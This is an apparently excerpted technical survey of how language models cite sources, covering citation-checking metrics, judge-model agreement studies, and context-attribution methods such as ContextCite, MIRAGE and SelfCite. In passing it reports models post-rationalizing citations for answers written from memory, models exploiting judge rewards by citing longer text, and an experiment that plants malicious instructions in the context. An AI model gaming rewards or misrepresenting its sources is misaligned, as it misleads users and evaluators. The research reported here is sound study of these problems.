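The quoted text is therefore accurate as long as the pointer is valid. An earlier version of the documentation described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers", and according to a guide to the feature, the feature will not cite documents or locations that the user did not provide. But the model still selects which sentence to cite and whether to cite at all. Anthropic advises developers who use the feature to extract data to check that every field has a citation, because the feature does not guarantee one.

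Anthropic's own example shows that the pointer is weak evidence that the model used the document. The document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The user asks what colour the grass and sky are, and the answer cites characters 0 to 20 for the claim that the grass is green. The quotation is exact and supports the claim, but any language model could have given the same answer without the document.

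### What happens inside a model when it cites

Van Dort and Heuss investigated what causes a model to produce the citation marker itself. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short factual questions, each with a single document, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory. Each question appeared in two prompts, one with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and one with an unrelated sentence of the same structure. After the model names the capital, it can open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop.

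The method, activation patching, works by moving part of the model's internal state from one run to the other. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. The researchers overwrite a small set of activations in one run with those from its partner and measure whether the model becomes more or less inclined to cite. They measure this inclination as a logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the opening bracket minus its score for the full stop. They then normalise it:

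score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If patching one component from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the difference from −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, which means the component restored half of the tendency to cite. Patching in the opposite direction shows how much of the tendency depends on the component.

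In the earliest layer, the model adds information to its representation of "Uganda" where the word appears in the document. This information then reaches the second "Uganda", in the question. Although the question is identical in both prompts, swapping the activations at its "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the activations there mark Uganda as something the document also mentions.

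Many components in the middle layers then contribute. One of the most important is an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in layer 15. Corrupting it removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. No head could produce a citation alone, and restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30% of that tendency. Citing seems to require several conditions at once, which makes it easy to disrupt and hard to induce. Later layers combine these signals and raise the score of the bracket.

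If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the model's representation of the answer should have been among the strongest influences on the citation, but it was not. It still had some influence, since van Dort and Heuss also report a cluster of effects at the answer's final tokens, where the earlier signals combine.

The choice of documents may also have favoured entity matching. The irrelevant documents were randomly chosen sentences that would rarely contain the name in the question, so matching the name was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A sentence about Uganda's climate, like the document about Berlin's nightlife in Wallat and colleagues' example, would have better tested whether the model checks for the answer or only for the name.

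Van Dort and Heuss next scaled the outputs of the important components. Multiplying the output of those that promote citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and had a negligible effect on the answers. Multiplying the output of the necessary ones by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations but slightly reduced accuracy. The first result is good evidence for their view that citing can run separately from answering, because the answers hardly changed. It also means a developer could make a model cite more without making it use the documents more. Across the full set of questions, amplifying the components that promote citing produced slightly more citations to irrelevant documents.

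The same components had some effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. Across 6,808 questions, the share of answers citing all the required documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The 0.1% baseline may be too low, because the scoring missed citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1".

The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the detailed tracing used questions built on a single template. Larger models, or models fine-tuned to cite, may work differently. Activation patching identifies components but not the pathways between them, so the sequence from matching names to writing the bracket is partly an interpretation. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, which would directly test whether the citation and the answer depend on the same processing of the document.

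## Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim

However a system attaches its citations, someone still has to check that each passage supports the sentence next to it. Most automatic checks follow the same four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Pair the claim with the passages it cites.
4. Ask an entailment model or a judge model whether those passages support the claim.

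The score is usually the share of claims that pass. Some methods skip a step, for example by treating each sentence as one claim.

### The "according to" test

Many of these checks use the definition of support from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). They call a statement s "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, if the system supplies a source P with it and an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately avoid judging truth, so a statement can pass even if P is wrong, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

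The statement must be a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time it refers to. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails because it doesn't say when. If the conversation was about Harrison's first solo album, the rater should check the source for the full claim that he was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.

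Support can involve some reasoning. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although the passage doesn't state his age. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films support a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but only for a reader who knows that these films make up the trilogy. Such background knowledge varies between people, so careful raters can disagree.

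In *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), raters said whether they could understand each response and whether the source fully supported it. A response passed if most raters said yes to both.

Human rating is slow and expensive, so Gao, Dai and colleagues also evaluated RARR, their system for finding sources for finished text, with AutoAIS, an automatic version in which an entailment model replaces the human rater. AutoAIS scores had a correlation of 0.74 with human scores, though AutoAIS was somewhat prone to passing sentences that people had rejected. Bohnet and colleagues also found a strong correlation and considered AutoAIS suitable for comparing systems during development, but they kept human ratings as the final measure.

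### Citation recall and precision

ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark by Gao, Yen and colleagues, turns the entailment check into two scores. It treats each sentence as one statement and uses an 11-billion-parameter entailment model. Let φ(passages, s) be 1 if the model classifies the passages as implying sentence s, and 0 otherwise.

The citation recall of a sentence s is 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

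Citation precision applies to each citation separately. A citation c is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage does not support the sentence by itself, and
- φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1, so the rest support the sentence without it.

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's precision is the average of its citations' scores.

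This rule allows redundant citations, so if two passages each support the whole sentence, both citations score 1. Gao, Yen and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite several sources for an important claim, and readers may welcome the extra sources for something like medical advice.

The rule handles partial support less well. Suppose a sentence cites three passages. The first supports half of the sentence, and the other two together support all of it. Under the rule, the first passage counts as irrelevant because it does not support the whole sentence alone and the other two do so without it, even though a reader might find it useful. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They knew of no model that could recognise partial support, and they got poor results when they tried ChatGPT.

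A poor answer can still get a high citation score. A system that copied out the top retrieved passage and cited it would score 99.4% on both citation measures, so the benchmark also scores correctness and fluency.

Citation recall also does not count supporting sources that the answer fails to cite. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing research systems, captures these with a separate measure, "citation thoroughness". In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. But ten accurate pairings of a statement with a source were possible, so its citation thoroughness is 4/10.

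### The Ragas faithfulness score

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score that needs neither citations nor reference answers. A language model splits the answer into short statements and then decides whether each one follows from the retrieved passages. The score is

F = supported statements / all statements

The faithfulness score from Es and colleagues measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer, not whether the model used that text. It checks each statement in the answer against everything the system retrieved, so it can't show whether a citation points to the right passage.

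The evaluation library DeepEval calculates faithfulness differently from Ragas, counting an answer as faithful if its claims do not contradict the passages. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a model given no passages scored 0.978 on this measure, while systems that retrieved passages scored about 0.90. The model without passages scored high because its claims had nothing to contradict. The Ragas formula should give such a model a score close to zero, since nothing follows from an empty context.

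### One answer and three scores

Suppose a system retrieves three short passages about Harrison. Passage 1 gives his birth date, 25 February 1943. Passage 2 states that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. Passage 3 states that he was the Beatles' lead guitarist. The system then writes a three-sentence answer, and a checker that makes no mistakes scores it.

| Sentence | Passages cited | Citation recall | Precision of each citation | Ragas statements supported |
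|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. | 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 0 | 2 of 2 |
| He was 25 when it came out. | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 of 1 |
| He was the Beatles' lead guitarist and wrote most of their songs. | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| **Whole answer** | | **2/3 = 0.67** | **3/5 = 0.60** | **4/5 = 0.80** |

In the first sentence, passage 3 is irrelevant because it does not support the claim and passage 2 is enough without it. The second sentence needs both of its passages, one for the birth date and one for the release date, so both citations count even though neither passage supports the claim alone. The third sentence counts as unsupported because no passage mentions who wrote the songs. Its citation therefore scores 0 for precision, whereas Ragas gives credit for the half of the sentence that the passage supports.

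If the first sentence had cited only passage 3, citation recall would have fallen to 1/3, but the Ragas score would still have been 0.80. None of the three scores would have changed if the model had written the answer from memory and picked the citations afterwards.

### How well the checkers agree with people

Real checkers make mistakes. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that ALCE's decisions matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. When ALCE labelled a citation irrelevant, people agreed in only 66.1% of cases, largely because of the problem with partial support.

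Es and colleagues report that Ragas matched people's judgements of faithfulness 95% of the time, but the task was much easier than deciding whether a single sentence goes slightly beyond its source. For each of 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events, ChatGPT wrote one answer with the page and one without it, and Ragas and people each chose the answer more faithful to the page. Many of the events happened after ChatGPT's training data ended, so the answers written without the page were probably easy to spot.

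*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, using answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics. The submissions were made to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. NIST's trained raters and GPT-4o labelled each sentence as having full, partial or no support from the first passage it cited. They chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "no support" for 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the raters.

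For another 4,165 pairs, the raters could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of this increase may be because raters deferred to the model. These pairs also came from different topics.

The human labels were not a reliable standard either. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to judge 537 of the disagreements afresh. Among the pairs that the first raters had labelled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original rater 31%. The original raters sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, or accepted a claim the passage did not support, possibly because they already knew it was true. GPT-4o's typical errors included treating "police" and "security specialists" as the same, overlooking the end of a sentence, and giving partial credit when only the theme matched.

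GPT-4o agreed with people much more closely about whole systems than about single sentences. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the submissions by average score, the rankings from people and from GPT-4o had a rank correlation above 0.79. Automatic checks are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether to trust a particular citation.

Newer judge models tend to make the opposite mistake, rejecting citations that do support their claims. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, on 624 claim-citation pairs from one long report. They had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as infinite. The judges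 rejected roughly 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of change, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their claims.

These error rates are somewhat uncertain. Only 18.4% of the pairs had good citations, so the rates of wrongful rejection are based on about 115 cases. Many of the unaltered claims must have lacked support too, which makes the report an unusual test. The price comparison is still useful. Leung and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between any of the eight judges in assessing factual support, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

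*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends calibrating judges against a set of reference labels rather than relying on a majority vote. It argues that judges differ in how strict they are, and that combining their verdicts does not show which level of strictness is right. Calibration matters more when developers use support scores as training rewards, because the model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

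### Where the check breaks down

Some errors occur when the answer is split into claims, before the judge checks them. The program that splits the answer is usually a language model too, and it can replace what the answer states with information from its training. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that this happened mainly when the instructions allowed the model to correct the text. Under neutral instructions, it affected only 0.2% to 0.3% of claims, but 2% to 3% of claims that contained a year. If an answer gives the wrong year and the splitter corrects it, the judge will approve a claim that the answer never made. The study did not measure how often this changes a final score.

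Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about what John said that omits the setting, a particular podcast episode about electric vehicles. Evidence about John's other remarks could then lead to the wrong verdict. The paper proposes adding the missing context back and checking whether the verdict changes. *TriQua* (2026) uses a simpler check. A judge model reads the claim alone, looks for words such as "he" or "this" that refer to something outside it, and then consults the original text.

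Leung and colleagues' results suggest that current judges catch wrong numbers and dates fairly easily when the source states the right ones. Claims like Harrison's age are harder because the checker must calculate the number. Subtle wording is also a problem. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that AutoAIS-style checkers were not yet reliable enough for some uses, and it cites related work in which researchers manipulated the checkers' scores by rewording a text without changing its meaning.

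Methods that check one passage at a time have trouble with evidence spread over several passages. ALCE joins all the cited passages together, but the TREC raters and GPT-4o judged only the first one. The organisers allowed up to 20 citations per sentence and did not have the resources to check them all. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), the following year's evaluation kept this restriction. Under such a rule, the sentence about Harrison's age would fail even though its two citations together prove it. Joining passages has a drawback too, since Thakur and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o judged better when it received one passage at a time.

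Long documents make both problems worse. The TREC raters overlooked statements in passages of only 500 to 1,000 characters, and a web page can be many times longer. Some programs shorten the page before passing it to the judge, which may remove the supporting sentence.

### Citation accuracy in search and research systems

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues had people check the output of early generative search engines and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Those systems are long out of date. More recent measurements vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

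| Study | System and period | Items checked | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, trending searches, March–April 2026 | 98,020 short claims | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, health questions, September 2026 | 12,175 cited statements | 56.7% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models as research agents, published May 2026 | Citations in reports on 130 questions | 39–77%, depending on the model |

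Google's AI Overviews are the generated summaries that appear above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and split the resulting overviews into short claims. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve.

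*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker support in the same product. The team submitted 3,611 health questions from a benchmark of realistic medical conversations and checked the statements with a small open model built for that task. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

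The questions probably account for some of the difference between 89.0% and 56.7%. Health questions averaging more than 40 words are harder to answer from a few pages than trending searches. The methods differ too. Xu and colleagues counted short claims, so a sentence that was half right could get half credit. Agnoli and colleagues used a checker that agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements and was stricter than they were in 16 of the 19 disagreements. They corrected the final figure for this, but a correction based on 100 statements is rough. They also left out statements that appeared unsupported if a cited page was unavailable, which would tend to raise the figure.

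Research agents write longer reports from more sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same search tools and checked every citation in three ways. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But a judge model rated the page as supporting the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, with Claude Opus 4.5 highest and GPT-5 Mini lowest. Newer models have since replaced these.

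The true figures are probably higher. Leung and colleagues, from the same team, tested judges for the same program, and those judges wrongly rejected many good citations. If the judge had rejected 30% of good citations and made no other errors, GPT-5.4's true score would have been about 68% rather than the reported 47.7%. The program also judges each citation separately, so it can reject claims that need two sources. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may belong to only some of them.

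Onweller and colleagues also found that support declined as they allowed more searching. When they raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%. They attribute this to information overload, which is plausible. But a report based on more searches may also contain more sentences that combine several sources, which this program checks poorly.

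Other measurements of research products are more favourable. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) pairs statements with the web addresses cited for them and measures the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement, averaged over tasks. A report with no such pairs scores zero. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports scores on this measure from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also describes DRACO, a stricter benchmark built from 100 tasks users had given Perplexity. The best system scored only 65% for citation quality on DRACO.

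A claim can fail this check because its citation is wrong or missing, even if the model didn't invent the claim. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. They compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received. This let them separate hallucinations, which had no basis in the material, from sentences that had a basis but lacked the right citations.

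In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. Agents that summarised one document at a time made errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sentences, compared with 16.8% to 92.5% for agents that combined material from several places. Hirsch and colleagues raised citation recall by 5% by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. Their automatic check matched people's labels for 38 of 50 sentences, so the percentages are approximate.

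### What a perfect check would miss

Even a perfect checker would approve a claim that accurately reflects a bad source. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the health overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. For some questions, the physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and the overviews made such a claim in 22.2% of these cases.

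Measures that count only existing citations also miss uncited claims. In the same study, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). These omissions would lower ALCE's recall but would not change the share of citations that are accurate.

Even a perfect entailment check would not detect post-rationalization, because a passage can support a sentence that the model wrote from memory. In experiments by Gao, Yen and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote sentences from memory without using any of the passages, and some still passed the check. The passages probably did support most of the sentences that passed.

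## Measuring influence by removing parts of the context

To find out whether a passage influenced an answer, researchers have to rerun the model that wrote the answer with a changed input. The simplest change is to delete the passage. If the model relied on it, the original answer should become less likely.

To measure how much a passage influenced an answer, researchers usually hold the original answer fixed and compute its probability with and without the passage in the prompt. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a program can feed it the answer one token at a time and multiply the probabilities of those tokens. Asking the model to answer again is a poor measure because it may give the same answer in different words. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) gave the name context attribution to the general task of finding the parts of the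 context (the text supplied with the question) that led the model to write a particular statement.

### Removing one piece at a time

The most direct method, leave-one-out, deletes each piece of the context in turn. Let Q be the question, R the response, and C a context consisting of sources s₁ to s_d, which are usually sentences or paragraphs. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of source sᵢ as

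LOO(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

If the response has a probability of 0.9 with the full context and 0.09 without the fourth sentence, that sentence scores log 10, or about 2.3. A sentence scores 0 if removing it doesn't change the probability, and a distracting sentence scores below 0 because the response becomes more likely without it.

Deleting part of a context can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. The probability of an answer about Charlie's travels would then fall partly because of this change in meaning.

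Leave-one-out is also slow. Scoring d sources takes d + 1 passes through the model, so a context of 100 sentences needs 101. Liu and colleagues cut this cost in three ways:

- **Caching.** A model processes text from left to right, so deleting the fiftieth sentence doesn't affect its calculations for the first 49. The program stores these and reuses them. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster.
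- **Hierarchy.** The program first deletes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the highest scores, and tests single sentences only within those. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA the two had a correlation of 0.97.
- **Proxy models.** A smaller model from the same family scores the large model's response. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

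Combining these methods made scoring more than 300 times faster but less accurate. At that speed, attributing a response takes about a thirtieth as long as generating it.

Using a proxy model is the riskiest of these shortcuts when the goal is to tell whether an answer came from the retrieved text or from the model's memory. A small model stores fewer facts than a large one, so it may depend heavily on a passage that the large model doesn't need. The correlations suggest that this was not a big problem on HotpotQA, but most sentences in that test are irrelevant to both models, which makes agreement easier.

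### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid testing every source separately by deleting many at once and working out afterwards which deletions mattered. Their method, ContextCite, has five steps:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random mask v, a list of d zeros and ones in which each source has an even chance of being kept (1) or deleted (0). Repeat this for, say, 32 masks.
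3. For each mask, calculate f(v), the probability of the original response when the prompt contains only the sources that the mask keeps.
4. Convert each probability to log odds, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line, but log odds have no such limits.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts g(v) from the mask, ĝ(v) = w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d + b. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of source i.

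The fitting method, LASSO, chooses the weights and the constant b to minimise

average of (g(v) − ĝ(v))² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

The part multiplied by λ penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it is also why few masks are enough. If k of the d sources matter, the number of masks needed grows roughly in proportion to k log d, so a much longer context needs only slightly more masks. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 masks to trace the answer mainly to two of those sentences.

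Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In one test they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the statement fell. In another they drew new random masks and checked whether the weights correctly ranked them by how likely the statement remained under each. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

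Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting each sentence, so no method can beat it at finding the single sentence whose deletion matters most. But it needs one pass per sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one of the datasets averaged 166 sentences. ContextCite uses 32 passes, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate still take about 32 times as much computation as generating the response. A program can run these passes in parallel and reuse them for every statement in the response.

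Both tests check whether the scores predict the effects of further deletions, so they assume that deletion is a good measure of use. In a third experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced a known cause by hiding malicious instructions in the context, such as an order to begin the answer with a certain phrase. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 85% and 90% of cases in two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini. This is good evidence that the method works when the influence is strong, but these cases are easy because the model would have been very unlikely to produce the same output from memory.

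Attribution can also explain errors that an entailment check only detects. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, an entailment model finds no support for the claim, but ContextCite can identify the misread sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence by giving Llama-3-8B the highest-scoring sources for one of its answers and asking whether they supported it. This predicted which answers were correct substantially better than giving it the whole context.

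Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that ContextCite can miss the sources of a statement that follows from earlier parts of the response, because it leaves those parts in place when scoring the statement. Suppose the response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the sentence that gives his birth year from the context makes the first statement less likely but barely affects the second, because the model can still work out his age from the first. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this by tracing a statement to the earlier statements it depends on, and then tracing those in turn. Adding this step to ContextCite raised the share of true sources it found in multi-turn conversations from 41.6% to 85.7% for one 7-billion-parameter model.

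### Looking at individual tokens

A long answer contains many words that would be there whatever the passages said. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore begin by finding the tokens that depend on the documents. Their method, MIRAGE, removes all the documents and compares the model's predictions at each token yᵢ of the answer:

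mᵢ = KL(predictions with the documents ‖ predictions without them)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. MIRAGE selects the tokens with unusually high KL divergence, for example those more than one standard deviation above the average for that answer.

It then traces each selected token back to the documents. Let yᵢ′ be the token that the model would have preferred without any documents. For every token j in the documents, MIRAGE calculates

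aⱼ = size of the gradient of [p(yᵢ) − p(yᵢ′)] with respect to token j

The gradient measures how much a tiny change in the model's numerical representation of token j would change the gap between the two probabilities. This step doesn't require removing any more of the context. MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring document tokens, such as the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a model answering a question about library alarms stated that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document about home security. An entailment model approved the citation, although the document explains how to stop a siren that has already gone off. MIRAGE found no document token that had influenced the sentence and left it without a citation.

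On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 83.4% of the time without tuning and 86.7% after calibration on 142 labelled examples. An entailment model agreed 84.2% of the time, but only after machine translation into English. On longer answers, MIRAGE's citations had a higher combined score for recall and precision than the models' own citations, at 45.6 versus 30.6 for one model and 27.6 versus 26.0 for another. The human labels record whether a document supports the answer, and an entailment model scored the citations on longer answers. These results therefore show that MIRAGE's citations are often correct, but the argument that they are faithful, meaning that the model used the cited documents, rests mainly on how the method works.

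MIRAGE requires two forward passes and then a more compute-intensive backward pass for each selected token. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model that they reach only through an interface.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, return to deleting one sentence at a time, but they compare the model's full set of predictions instead of only the probability of the token it wrote. Their method, ARC-JSD, scores a sentence cᵢ by adding up the change at every token rⱼ of the response:

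score(cᵢ) = Σⱼ JSD(predictions for rⱼ with C ‖ predictions for rⱼ with C without cᵢ)

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. KL divergence has no upper limit and can become very large when one distribution gives a token almost no probability.

In one example, a small model answered that a mosquito has two wings. ARC-JSD traced this to a sentence describing mosquitoes as having "a pair of wings", and the word "two" in the answer accounted for the largest change. Unlike the leave-one-out score, the ARC-JSD score is never negative, so a distracting sentence whose removal makes the answer more likely also gets a positive score.

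Li and colleagues counted a result as correct if the sentence ranked highest was marked in the dataset as evidence for the answer. By this standard, ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the alternatives, including ContextCite. ARC-JSD needs a model pass for every sentence, so with contexts averaging 94 sentences, ContextCite with 32 masks needed less compute, though it was less accurate. The standard again depends on which sentences support the answer, since it assumes that a model that answered correctly used the marked sentence.

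### Necessary and sufficient citations

These methods find sources for a finished answer. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to judge the citations that a model writes itself. They reason that a citation is necessary if removing the cited text makes the statement much less likely, and sufficient if the statement remains likely when the cited text is all that is left. Let r be a statement and E the sentences it cites:

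necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The full context appears in both formulas with opposite signs, so it cancels when they are added:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

For example, suppose the statement has a probability of 0.8 with the full context, 0.1 without the cited sentences and 0.7 with only those sentences. Necessity is log 8, or 2.08. Sufficiency is log 0.875, or −0.13, which means the statement is nearly as probable with the cited sentences alone as with the full context. The reward is log 7, or 1.95.

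Chuang and colleagues first used this reward to choose among citations. They started with LongCite-8B, a model already fine-tuned to cite sentences. For each statement it wrote, they sampled ten possible citations, discarded most of those longer than 384 tokens, and kept the one with the highest reward. The differences in reward can be small. In a summary of a government report, citing the three correct sentences scored 0.578, while replacing one of them with an irrelevant sentence scored 0.547.

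They then trained the model to write the better citations directly. They used pairs of responses to 2,000 questions. Both responses in a pair made the same statements, but the preferred one had the citations that the reward had selected, and the other had the model's original citations. GPT-4o scored the results on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents.

| System | Average citation F1 |
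|---|---|
| ContextCite with 256 masks, on answers from Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| LongCite-8B after training | 77.9 |
| LongCite-8B after training, best of ten citations | 79.1 |
| Anthropic's Citations feature with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3 |

F1 combines citation recall and precision. The result against Anthropic's feature is impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters, although the Claude model used in the comparison is about two years old.

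The training was easy to get wrong. The reward tends to favor slightly longer citations, and a model trained on these pairs learned to cite more text without choosing it better. Its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until both responses in a pair cited the same number of sentences, which raised F1 to 71.5. Training on 8,000 questions instead of 2,000 lowered F1 to 64.4 and nearly doubled citation length.

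GPT-4o's scores measure whether the cited sentences support the statement, so SelfCite's results show that a reward based on influence can improve citation correctness without human labels. Chuang and colleagues did not test whether the new citations were also more faithful, though the reward gives some reason to expect that they were. The training also leaves the statements in each pair unchanged, so it teaches the model which sentences to cite but does not reward it for relying more on the documents. Other methods use masking to reward answers that rely on the evidence.

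### When two passages state the same fact

Deletion gives misleading results when the context contains the same information twice. Suppose a system retrieves two passages, A and B, that both state the answer. The answer has a probability of 0.95 with both passages, 0.94 with either one alone and 0.20 with neither. To keep the arithmetic simple, take differences between plain probabilities instead of logarithms:

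- Deleting A lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, so A scores 0.01.
- Deleting B does the same, so B also scores 0.01.
- Deleting both lowers it from 0.95 to 0.20, a drop of 0.75.

Neither passage would appear to matter under leave-one-out, although together they account for most of the answer's probability. Taking logarithms doesn't help, since removing either passage alone still gives a score of about 0.01, while removing both lowers the log probability by 1.56. Search results often repeat one another, so this situation is common.

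ContextCite handles this case better because some of its random masks delete both passages. If the four possible combinations occur equally often and the penalty is negligible, the linear fit gives each passage a weight of about 2.2 in log odds, so both clearly register as influential. The fit is still inaccurate, because it predicts a probability of 0.40 with neither passage and the true figure is 0.20. The problem is worse with more copies. If five passages state the same fact, only one mask in 32 would delete them all, so a run of 32 masks could easily include none that do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear formula may fail in such cases and suggest holding back a few masks to check its predictions.

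SelfCite's reward is higher for citing both passages. Citing A alone gives log 0.94 − log 0.94 = 0, because removing A leaves B, which supports the answer equally well. Citing both gives log 0.95 − log 0.20 = 1.56. The separate scores are more informative than the total here, since they show that A is sufficient but not necessary.

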